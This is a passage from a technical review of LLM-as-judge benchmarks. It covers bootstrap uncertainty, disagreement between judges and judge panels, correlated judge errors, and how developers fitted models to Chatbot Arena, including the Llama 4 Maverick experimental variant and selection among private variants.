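A pair of models is resolved if the leading model stays ahead in at least 95% of the repetitions. Otherwise the pair is unresolved, and the benchmark has not established which model is better. Raising the threshold to 97.5% changes the number of unresolved pairs by at most one for any judge.

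The second step is what makes the bootstrap paired. Two models tend to do well on the same prompts, for example those where the baseline's answer is poor. A sample with many such prompts raises both scores and leaves the difference between them largely unchanged. In Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error (SE) of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

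where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions.

Suppose model A scores 64 and model B scores 60, each with a standard error of 2 points, and their errors correlate at 0.6. The standard error of the difference is √(4 + 4 − 4.8) = 1.79 points, so the 4-point lead is 2.24 standard errors. Ignoring the correlation raises the standard error to √8 = 2.83 points, making the lead only 1.41 standard errors. A would stay ahead in about 99% of paired resamples but only 92% of unpaired ones, so the two models can be separated only if the analysis accounts for the pairing.

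Checking whether the confidence intervals overlap is even less sensitive. In this example, A's 95% interval runs from 60.1 to 67.9 and B's from 56.1 to 63.9, so the models would not count as separated under LMSYS's separability statistic. Ayyagari also warns against the opposite mistake of relying on each model's result against the baseline. Two models with win rates of 80% and 78% both clearly beat the baseline, but this does not show which is better.

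### Noise from the prompts and noise from the runs

Ayyagari ran the bootstrap in three ways to find out how much of the uncertainty comes from the judge's flips. The first resampled the prompts but used the average of the ten runs for each, which removes most of the judge's randomness. The second kept the prompts fixed and varied only the runs. The third varied both. The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs among the ten models each version left unresolved.

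| Benchmark and judge | Prompts only | Runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Haiku | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Haiku | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Two thirds of the neighbouring pairs in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking are unresolved, and a perfectly consistent judge would leave just as many unresolved. Across all seven combinations, adding run noise to prompt noise left only one more pair unresolved.

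Run noise adds so little because independent standard errors combine by adding their squares. Suppose the choice of prompts gives the difference between two models a standard error of 1.8 points, as in the example above, and Gemini's flips give it a standard error of 1 point. The combined standard error is √(1.8² + 1²), or about 2.1 points. This raises the lead needed to resolve a pair from 3.0 points to 3.4, so only pairs with leads between those values become unresolved.

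These counts depend on how close the tested models are in quality. The count may also be higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval partly because Arena-Hard has fewer prompts.

The noise that Ayyagari attributes to prompts also includes luck in the models' answers. Each model answered each prompt once, so when a model loses on a prompt, the bootstrap cannot distinguish a prompt that suits the model badly from a single poor answer. Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score into these two parts:

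variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question) / n

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from variation between questions and from variation between a model's answers to the same question, for many pairs of models on tests with known answers. Variation between answers usually contributed more. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to answers. Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a test much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for statistical significance if each answers once and the analysis doesn't pair their results by question. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging answers as well lowers it to between 2 and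 4.

If chat benchmarks behave the same way, several answers per prompt would resolve some of Ayyagari's pairs without any new prompts, but this is uncertain because Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers. Ayyagari's models also answered at temperature zero, where repeated answers vary less. But a low temperature does not necessarily reduce the total noise, because a model that always gives its most probable answer can be consistently unlucky on a particular question. On the programming test CRUXEval, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, with more of it due to the questions at 0.2.

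### The choice of judge

Two judges evaluating the same answers disagreed on the ranking much more than two runs of one judge did. The next table gives Kendall's tau between judges, with the approximate number of reversed pairs out of 45 in brackets.

| Judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Haiku | 0.87 (3) | 0.87 (3) |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 (8) | 0.96 (1) |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 (13) | – |
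| Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 (5) | 0.91 (2) |
| Haiku and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 (10) | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 (5) | – |

On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini ordered about one pair of models differently, and two runs of Sonnet 4.5 about two. This variation between runs is too small to explain the eight pairs on which the two judges disagree. Much of their disagreement is in the middle of the ranking, where many neighbouring models are not clearly separated and a slight difference in the judges' preferences can swap them. Ayyagari does not report how many of the 45 pairs would reverse with a fresh sample of prompts, so we can't tell from the study whether the prompts or the judge matter more.

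Truncated answers may also explain the low values on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13% of those on Arena-Hard. One judge may penalize an unfinished answer heavily while another evaluates only what is there. The cap hardly affected AlpacaEval, where Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on all but about one pair. Difficult prompts could produce the same difference between the benchmarks, and only a rerun with complete answers would distinguish the two explanations.

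The tau of 0.42 between Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Two random rankings of ten models would show a correlation at least this strong about 11% of the time. This tests whether the two rankings are related at all, not whether they disagree. The true agreement could be considerably higher or lower than 0.42.

On MT-Bench, the judges also used the ten-point scale differently. Gemini gave an average grade of 9.58, Sonnet 4.5 gave 8.33, Haiku gave 7.90 and Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. This range of almost 2 points supports Zheng and colleagues' warning about absolute grades, so grades from different judges can't be compared. Leniency alone does not affect the ranking, because it raises every model's grade, but an average of 9.58 leaves little room to tell good models apart.

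In a second MT-Bench study, *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models each answered the benchmark's 80 questions ten times and graded all the answers. The choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a score based on one answer per question and one judge. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ayyagari's finding that prompts are the main source of noise, because Ayyagari's bootstrap keeps the judge fixed, while *CyclicJudge* treats it as a random choice. The 94% also includes differences in the judges' leniency, which are distinct from differences in how they rank the models.

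The judges in *CyclicJudge* also disagreed on the order. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge, but the other four judges put it last by a wide margin, and it was last on the average of all five. The models ranged from a small open one to the best available, so even large differences in quality did not guarantee the same order from every judge.

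### Fifteen expected orderings

Ayyagari also tested 15 expectations about which of two models would score higher. Seven follow from how a company positions its models, such as Google placing Gemini 2.5 Pro above Flash. Two assume that a newer model beats an older one, four come from public leaderboards, and two are Ayyagari's own guesses. An expectation counts as met for a judge only if it holds in all ten of that judge's runs.

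Twelve of the 15 survived with Gemini as the judge, and eight survived with every judge that evaluated them. The other seven failed in different ways.

Llama 4 Maverick should beat the older Llama 3.3 70B on AlpacaEval. It did in all ten runs with each of Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 as judge, but in only six of ten with Gemini. The models' win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%, a difference of two or three prompts out of 805. At Gemini's average flip rate, the run-to-run standard error of this difference is about 0.8 points, so a model with a true lead of 0.3 points would come out ahead in about 64% of runs. This kind of instability caused one other ordering to fail, which Sonnet 4.5 reversed in a single run.

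The judges also disagreed consistently about some pairs. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Qwen3-235B in all ten runs that it judged, but lost in all 30 runs judged by the three Claude models. Gemini may have favoured its own answers, but the judges may also have treated cut-off answers differently. The agreement among the Claude judges is weaker evidence than it seems, since all three come from the same company.

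Ayyagari also counts the comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Opus 4.1 as a disagreement of this kind. Opus 4.5 won all ten runs judged by Gemini, five of the ten judged by Haiku, and four of the ten judged by each Sonnet model. The Claude judges' results look more like a near tie than a firm preference for the older model.

In the remaining two failures, every judge contradicted the expectation. Ayyagari expected Qwen3-235B to beat Qwen3-Next-80B on AlpacaEval because it is larger, but the smaller model won every run with all three judges. The smaller model wrote longer answers, which judges often reward, but it still won after two corrections for length. The result is stable, so the mistake was probably to assume that a larger model must be better. Ayyagari also guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 would beat Qwen3-235B. Every judge contradicted this too, but after correction for length,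 the winner depended on the judge and the correction method.

Without these two guesses, 12 of 13 orderings hold with Gemini and 8 hold with every judge. The drop from 12 to 8 probably still overstates the effect of changing judges, because each extra judge adds ten runs in which an ordering can fail. If orderings are instead decided by which model won most of a judge's runs, the Claude judges overturn three of the 12 rather than four. Ayyagari also chose the orderings rather than drawing them at random from published claims, so their failure rate is weak evidence of how many published comparisons are wrong.

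Finding two models in the same order in every run does not settle their ranking. All judges saw the same prompts, and a new sample of prompts could change the order.

### A reporting protocol

Ayyagari considers a lead of less than 3 points on Arena-Hard, or less than 0.2 points on MT-Bench, too small to support a claim that one model is better. For published results, the study recommends that researchers:

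- run each judge at least five times, with caching disabled, and publish the scores from every run;
- state the judge's version, temperature and reasoning budget;
- report how many comparisons the judge wavered on, and the flip rate among those;
- treat neighbouring models as tied when the paired bootstrap does not separate them;
- give the probability that a new method beats its actual competitor, and not only its win rate against the baseline;
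- use at least two judges from different model families, or limit the claim to the judge they used.

The study's results suggest that averaging five runs is one of the less useful of these measures for ranking models. In the earlier example, with standard errors of 1.8 points from the prompts and 1 point from the runs, averaging five runs lowers the total standard error from about 2.1 points to 1.9. Using the same number of verdicts on 2,500 different prompts would lower it to 0.9. New prompts take more work to collect, and every model must answer them, but repeated runs cannot replace them. Repeated runs are more useful for detecting an unusually erratic judge, which would take only a few hundred comparisons.

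Adding a second judge matters more than rerunning the first, since it can expose a bias that the first repeats in every run, and it need not double the cost. Zhu and colleagues assign judges to answers in rotation, so each judge grades an equal share and its leniency affects every model equally. With five verdicts per question, the top model differed from the full five-judge panel's choice in 51% of their resamples when a single judge graded, and in 20% when judges rotated. The test used the full panel's average as the reference, so it does not show whether the panel was right.

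## What agreement within a judge panel shows

Combining several judges should remove biases that differ from judge to judge, because one judge's bias toward a model offsets another's bias against it. A bias that all the judges share remains, and it also makes them agree.

### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024) replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies, Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard, the panel's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4's ranking and between 0.676 and 0.730 for those of the individual members. The panel cost at most a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

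These values are consistent with a ranking of nine models in which the panel would have reversed four pairs and GPT-4 would have reversed six. A difference of two pairs could easily be due to chance.

The study's question-answering tests are better evidence that biases cancel. Human annotators checked the models' answers against a reference answer, so Verga and colleagues could compare the accuracy each judge gave a model with the accuracy people gave it. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the deviations from the human figures had a standard deviation of 6.1 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 2.2 points with the panel. On another set of questions, each judge model got its most generous score from itself, a bias that a panel of three dilutes.

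The panel agreed with the annotators only about as well as its best member did, though. Across three sets of simpler questions, its kappa was higher than the best member's on two, by 0.014 and 0.004, and lower on the third, by 0.006. But the best member varied, with Haiku leading on two sets and Command R on the other.

*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) tested a much larger panel on a more subjective task. Twenty models wrote 100 descriptions of personal conflicts, gave advice on all of them, and judged each other's advice. Twelve of the 20 rated themselves higher than the whole council did, but excluding self-ratings barely changed the ranking. The study also collected 1,343 ratings of nine of the models from 102 people. The council's ranking had a tau of 0.72 with the people's ranking, compared with 0.33 for Arena's general ranking. One member, DBRX, matched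 the people's ranking about as well as the full council did.

The council could not cancel a bias in the test itself. Every judge compared each answer with one from the same baseline model, Qwen1.5-32B. The larger Qwen1.5-110B ranked first, ahead of GPT-4o, although it was 20th on Arena. Zhao and colleagues suspect that using a Qwen model as the baseline gave Qwen1.5-110B an advantage. If so, the bias affected all 20 judges' comparisons, and adding more judges would not have removed it.

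### Voting, averaging and Kendall's W

A panel can combine its verdicts by vote or by average, and the two methods can pick different winners. Suppose three judges grade model A's answer one point above model B's, and two judges grade B's four points above A's. A wins the vote, but B's average is one point higher. Voting limits the influence of an extreme judge but ignores the size of each preference. With three or more models, it can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Averaging takes the size of each preference into account, but gives more weight to judges that spread their grades widely.

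Zhao and colleagues also counted every judge's verdict as a separate result instead of first combining the verdicts on each answer. This separated 90.5% of model pairs at 95% confidence, compared with 73.7% for majority voting, 74.7% for averaging and 53.3% for a typical single judge. The 90.5% is probably too high, because 20 verdicts on the same answer are not independent, and a bootstrap that resamples them individually makes the confidence intervals too narrow. When Zhao and colleagues drew both the judges and the conflicts at random, 19 judges and 100 conflicts separated only 64% of pairs.

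Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures how closely a whole panel's rankings agree. Each judge ranks the models, and each model's ranks are added up. If the judges agree, the best model has a very low total and the worst a very high one. If they do not, the totals are all similar. With m judges, n models, no ties, and S for the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean,

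W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Suppose two judges rank four models A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. The models' rank totals are 4, 5, 9 and 12, and the squared deviations from their mean of 7.5 add up to S = 41. Kendall's W is then 12 × 41 / (9 × 60), or about 0.91, compared with 1 for identical rankings.

W is a rescaled average of Spearman's rho over all pairs of judges:

average rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

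If four judges' rankings were unrelated, the average rho would be about 0 and W about 0.25. W therefore makes agreement look stronger than the average rho does, especially in a small panel.

### Four judges in Magis-Bench

One of the highest agreement values for a judge panel comes from *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian law benchmark. It gave 23 models 74 questions from eight recent exams for judgeships. Fifty-eight ask for legal analysis and 16 for a complete civil or criminal judgment. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 graded every answer from 0 to 10, using the examiners' official rubrics. W was 0.984. The average tau between two judges was 0.913, so two judges typically ordered 11 of the 253 pairs of models differently.

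The models' wide range of ability explains much of this agreement. Average scores run from 1.82 for the small Qwen3-8B to 6.97 for Gemini 3 Pro. In the per-judge scores that Pires and colleagues report, 210 pairs of models have average scores more than 0.4 points apart, and all four judges put each of these pairs in the same order. The judges disagree on the order of 20 of the remaining 43 pairs. On these 43 close pairs, the average tau between two judges is about 0.49.

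Some of that drop comes from selecting close pairs, as with the chat benchmarks, but a W of 0.984 is clearly weak evidence about neighbouring models.

The judges also graded the same answers. If a model happened to write a poor answer to one question, all four judges could mark it down, which would make their rankings more alike. High agreement is therefore no evidence that another examination would give the same order. Resampling the examinations gave the top model a 95% interval from 6.34 to 7.56, and the intervals of the top five models overlap.

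Rubrics probably also helped the judges agree, because they give every judge the same legal points to look for and the marks each is worth. Pires and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer all the questions with access to the rubrics, and the judges gave these answers an average of 9.96, so they do reward answers that follow the rubric. But the study has no run without rubrics and no comparison with another kind of task, so it cannot establish how much the rubrics or the subject contributed.

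A shared developer is a poor explanation for agreement between judges. Two of the four judges are Google models, but their tau of 0.897 is tied for the lowest of any pair in the panel. Self-preference seems small. Gemini 3 Pro scored itself 0.62 points higher than the other judges did, but it also scored the average model about 0.54 points higher.

Pires and colleagues also removed each judge in turn, and each resulting ranking had a tau of at least 0.976 with the full panel's. This shows that no single judge determined the result. But the rankings would agree just as closely if all four judges overrated formal or wordy answers, a possibility that Pires and colleagues raise. They plan to have people grade a sample of the answers.

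### Twelve unanimous judges and one voter

In September 2026, the Arena team published a comparison of twelve judges with voters on 1,460 English battles from that year, which Han and Kim summarize. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. When the judges were unanimous, the voter agreed with them in only 60.6% of battles.

How much of this disagreement could come from erratic voters depends on how reliable a single vote is. Let v be the chance that a voter picks the answer most readers would prefer, and u the chance that the unanimous panel picks it. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

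uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)

If v, the chance that a voter sides with most readers, were 0.606, a panel that always sided with most readers would produce the observed 60.6% agreement with voters. Voters would then do little better than chance, which is possible when both answers are good. If v were 0.75, the panel would side with most readers 71% of the time.

We can estimate v roughly from how often people agree with each other. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, two people agreed on about 80% of verdicts, which gives a v of about 0.89 if all comparisons are equally hard. The unanimous panel would then match the verdict of most readers only 64% of the time. But those tests included much weaker models, so their comparisons were probably easier than the battles of 2026. We can tell from the 60.6% that a unanimous panel predicts an individual voter poorly, but not how often the panel was wrong.

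Testing judges against known correct answers avoids the noise in human votes. *Reliability without Validity* collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, each judge agreed with people on 79% to 85% of verdicts, excluding ties. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same judges scored from 65% to 96%. Judges that match human preferences about equally often can therefore differ greatly in how well they spot errors, and if a panel gives them equal votes, several weak judges can outvote a strong one.

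The study also reports that kappa on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement, and attributes the gap to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, well above the best judge's 0.51. Ties may also contribute to the gap, since the raw figures leave them out and the kappas apparently include them.

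A judge's agreement with itself is no better evidence of accuracy. In the same study, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, yet it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a smaller position bias. Judges that favoured the same position would also agree with each other, unless the panel saw every pair in both orders.

### Errors shared by nine judges

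*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine judges from seven model families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the one that most of 100 people had chosen, a much less noisy standard than a single vote. The main test had 1,000 items.

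All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If nine judges of this accuracy made independent errors, they would hardly ever be unanimous and wrong. On the items where they disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so unanimity was still a useful sign of accuracy, but a much weaker one than nine independent judges would provide.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. The majority did worse than the best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two similar data sets, and by 2.8 points on RewardBench, where judges choose between two chatbot answers. Han and Kim's five-judge majority also failed to beat their best single judges. However, both studies needed human labels to identify the best judge.

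Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation across all pairs from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy improved the main result by only 0.2 points.

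Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers to ambiguous questions, since people often disagreed about these sentences. But the judges' errors remained strongly correlated on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

### The effective number of judges

Correlated errors reduce the value of a panel by an amount that is easy to calculate. If every judge's errors have the same variance s², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, the average of n judges' errors has the variance

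s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent judges would have a variance of s² / k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges with an average correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation r can never raise this number above 1 / r, which is about 1.7 here. Kohli's nine judges, with a correlation of 0.391, are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

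The formula assumes that all judges' errors have equal variance, and it can mislead when they don't. If two judges make independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 3 points, the formula counts them as two judges. But the error in their average score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is worse than using the better judge alone. The formula also describes averages, and is only a guide to majority votes. It leaves out any constant error that all judges share, such as giving every long answer an extra point.

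Kohli's figure of about two judges seems low partly because people are not independent by this measure either. Ten human labels per item, drawn from the 100, were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across the three sets of sentences, still about twice as many as the nine models were worth.

Adding more models helps little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement on the same three tasks with 32 judges and found that the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. It did somewhat better at reproducing how people's answers were divided, matching 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

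Choosing judges that make different mistakes is more promising. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with less accurate but less similar ones. This raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and finding the replacements required knowing the correct answers.

Errors that judges share matter less for a ranking than these figures suggest if the errors are independent from one prompt to the next. In that case, five judges with a correlation of 0.6 on 100 prompts reduce judging noise about as much as one judge on 147 prompts, but they need 500 verdicts instead of 147. Using one judge on 500 prompts is therefore better, unless that judge is biased towards particular models.

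A panel protects against that bias only if its members' preferences for models differ. In Han and Kim's data, the preferences of Haiku and Flash-Lite hardly differed. Their deviations from voters' preferences for the five providers have a correlation of 0.99. Five providers is a small sample, but by the formula, the two judges together count as barely more than one when used to check for such preferences.

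## Models tuned or selected for one evaluator

A developer can raise a model's rank on one evaluator by training the model to suit that evaluator, or by testing several versions on it and publishing only the best. Either method may also improve the model in general. A model is fitted to one evaluator if it gains there by matching the evaluator's prompts or the preferences of its judges, and the gain does not appear on other evaluators. A high rank on Arena therefore does not prove that a model is fitted to Arena, even if the developer was aiming for that rank.

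### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, a model of that name ranked second on Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the model that people could download. Meta's launch statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison, 2025), attributes the Arena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" in the middle of a list of the released model's strengths. The wording was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first took the two for the same model and then added a correction.

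Meta had entered the Arena version as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". On 8 April, in a statement that Willison quotes, Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from developers, and they published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these battles were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

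Arena then tested the released version, which came 32nd according to a user's post of 11 April, quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AINews reports that the released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Meta said it had optimized the experimental version for "conversationality" and that it regularly tries out different versions. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. But readers could not tell from the label that the result did not apply to the model they could download.

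Both ranks come from Arena, so the fall from 2nd to 32nd shows that Arena's voters strongly preferred the customized version. Judging whether the customization was useful elsewhere would require that version's results on other evaluators, but Meta's launch statement gives only its Arena score. Meta's stated aim and the style of the answers make fit to Arena a plausible explanation for the gap, but it has not been fully tested.

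The released version's low rank has better support. On SEAL Showdown, which has different voters, it came last or close to last among 13 model settings in September 2025. Much of the apparent disagreement between Arena and other evaluators over Maverick therefore came from comparing two different models with the same name.

### Training on Arena data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured how much a model gains from training on Arena data. Many of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The team fine-tuned three copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each on about 166,000 examples, varying only the share that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages.

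Each model then answered Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of a baseline model, Llama 3.1 8B. The only other benchmark was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted gain of 112% is relative to the starting value. The absolute rise is 26.4 percentage points, from 23.5% to 49.9%. With 500 prompts, the difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. Accuracy on MMLU did not improve, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit is highly specific to Arena.

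LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the experiment did not measure performance on Arena, because Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues justified using Arena-Hard by citing its reported 98.6% agreement with human rankings, but that figure comes from comparing 20 different models. Training that brings a model closer to GPT-4o's preferences could raise its Arena-Hard score much more than its standing with voters.

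MMLU is also a poor test of whether the gain was specific to Arena-Hard. Models acquire most of the knowledge MMLU tests before fine-tuning, so a model could learn to write much more helpful answers and still get the same score. If the Arena examples included answers from stronger models, imitating them might have improved the small model's answers to all kinds of prompts. A second chat benchmark, with prompts from another source and a different judge, would have been a better test. The experiment shows that training on Arena data greatly improves Arena-Hard scores, but not how much of the gain comes from fitting that benchmark.

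Singh and colleagues also suggest that developers could prepare for particular prompts, since Arena's visitors often repeat each other. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. The possible gain is limited. If a model that normally wins half its battles won every battle on the 9% of prompts it had seen before, its win rate would rise to 54.5%, worth about 31 Arena points, and no real model would win all of those battles. Learning what Arena's visitors generally ask and prefer could matter more, because it would affect every battle.

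Some developers have far more of this data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena disputes their figure of about 9% for open-source models and puts the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this difference arises because Singh and colleagues count models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences separately from open-source models. Their two categories add up to 38.6%.

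### Selection among private variants

A developer can also raise its published Arena score without any training. Suppose it privately tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score. The variants' scores differ only by luck, and if that noise follows a bell curve, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value.

To convert this into Arena points, start with the standard error of a Bradley–Terry score after n battles against equally strong opponents, which is about 2/√n. One unit on that scale is 400/ln(10), or about 174 Arena points, so

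noise in Arena points = 347 / √n

After 3,000 votes, this is 6.3 points. The table shows the expected error in the published score.

| Equally good variants tested | Standard deviations above the true score | Arena points after 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 |

For 50 variants, Singh and colleagues estimate the effect of luck alone at 17.7 points, and LMArena estimates it at about 11. The first figure is higher because it comes from an approximation, √(2 ln N), that is too high for small numbers of variants. The two estimates are fairly close, and an effect of this size can change the order of neighbouring models.

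The larger figure in the dispute, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, comes from a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which the variants truly differ in strength. Elsewhere in their paper, the gain is about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena objects that the result depends on how widely the variants differ, and that Singh and colleagues chose this spread arbitrarily. The objection is sound because that choice almost entirely determines the size of the gain.

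The two sides also disagree about whether such a gain is an error. Suppose the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and the best of ten variants would be expected to score about 32 points above the average. True differences account for an expected 20²/21², or 91%, of that gain, so about 29 points are real and 3 are luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias, while LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

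A real advantage on Arena means only that its voters prefer the variant, which may be more accurate or just chattier. If the developer picks the variant that scores highest, selection can fit a model to those voters' preferences just as training can. New votes from the same kind of visitors will confirm the higher score, so only another evaluator could show whether the variant is more accurate.

To count the variants developers tested, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta tested all of its models in the run-up to Llama 4. The counts are approximate because, as the study acknowledges, models sometimes misidentify themselves. The private scores remain unknown, so it is unclear how Meta chose among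 its variants or what it gained. If all 27 were equally good, picking the top scorer after 3,000 votes each would add about 13 points by luck, probably far too little to explain a difference of 30 places between two versions of Maverick.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, a model that accepts images, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. The result is still a fair demonstration of selection, because a developer who published only the higher-scoring copy would have gained several places from noise.

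Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097 on Arena, with nine models between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably a real difference in how much Arena's voters liked them. Both versions had been candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. Choosing the version with the higher Arena score would therefore have meant favouring Arena over the benchmarks on which the other version did better.

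LMArena denies giving large companies a secret advantage. It published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and says that any developer can submit as many variants as its capacity allows. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It has separately counted more than 300 pre-release tests. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so its earlier rules were apparently less clear on this point.

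### GPT-4o mini and style control

A model can also match an evaluator's preferences without any evidence that its developer aimed for them. In 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high on Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, published by LMSYS in August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tested whether the length and formatting of answers could explain these rankings.

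They used style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic(s(A) − s(B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists). Each g measures how strongly that difference sways voters. To calculate z, Li and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers by their total. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore have a length difference of 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a difference of only 0.02.

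The regression estimates the models' scores and the style effects together. It can separate the two because each model's answers vary in style from battle to battle. If models win more often in the battles where their answers are unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. Suppose the length effect is 0.6 and model A's answers are always twice as long as those of an otherwise equal model B. Length then adds 0.2 to A's side of the formula. This gives A 55% of the votes and a lead of about 35 Arena points, which style control removes.

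With all four controls, GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest GPT-4o. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

These changes suggest that presentation contributed to GPT-4o mini's rank, but not that OpenAI tuned the model for Arena. They also don't show that the model's style suits only Arena. Many LLM judges also favour long answers, so the same style could raise a model's score on several evaluators.

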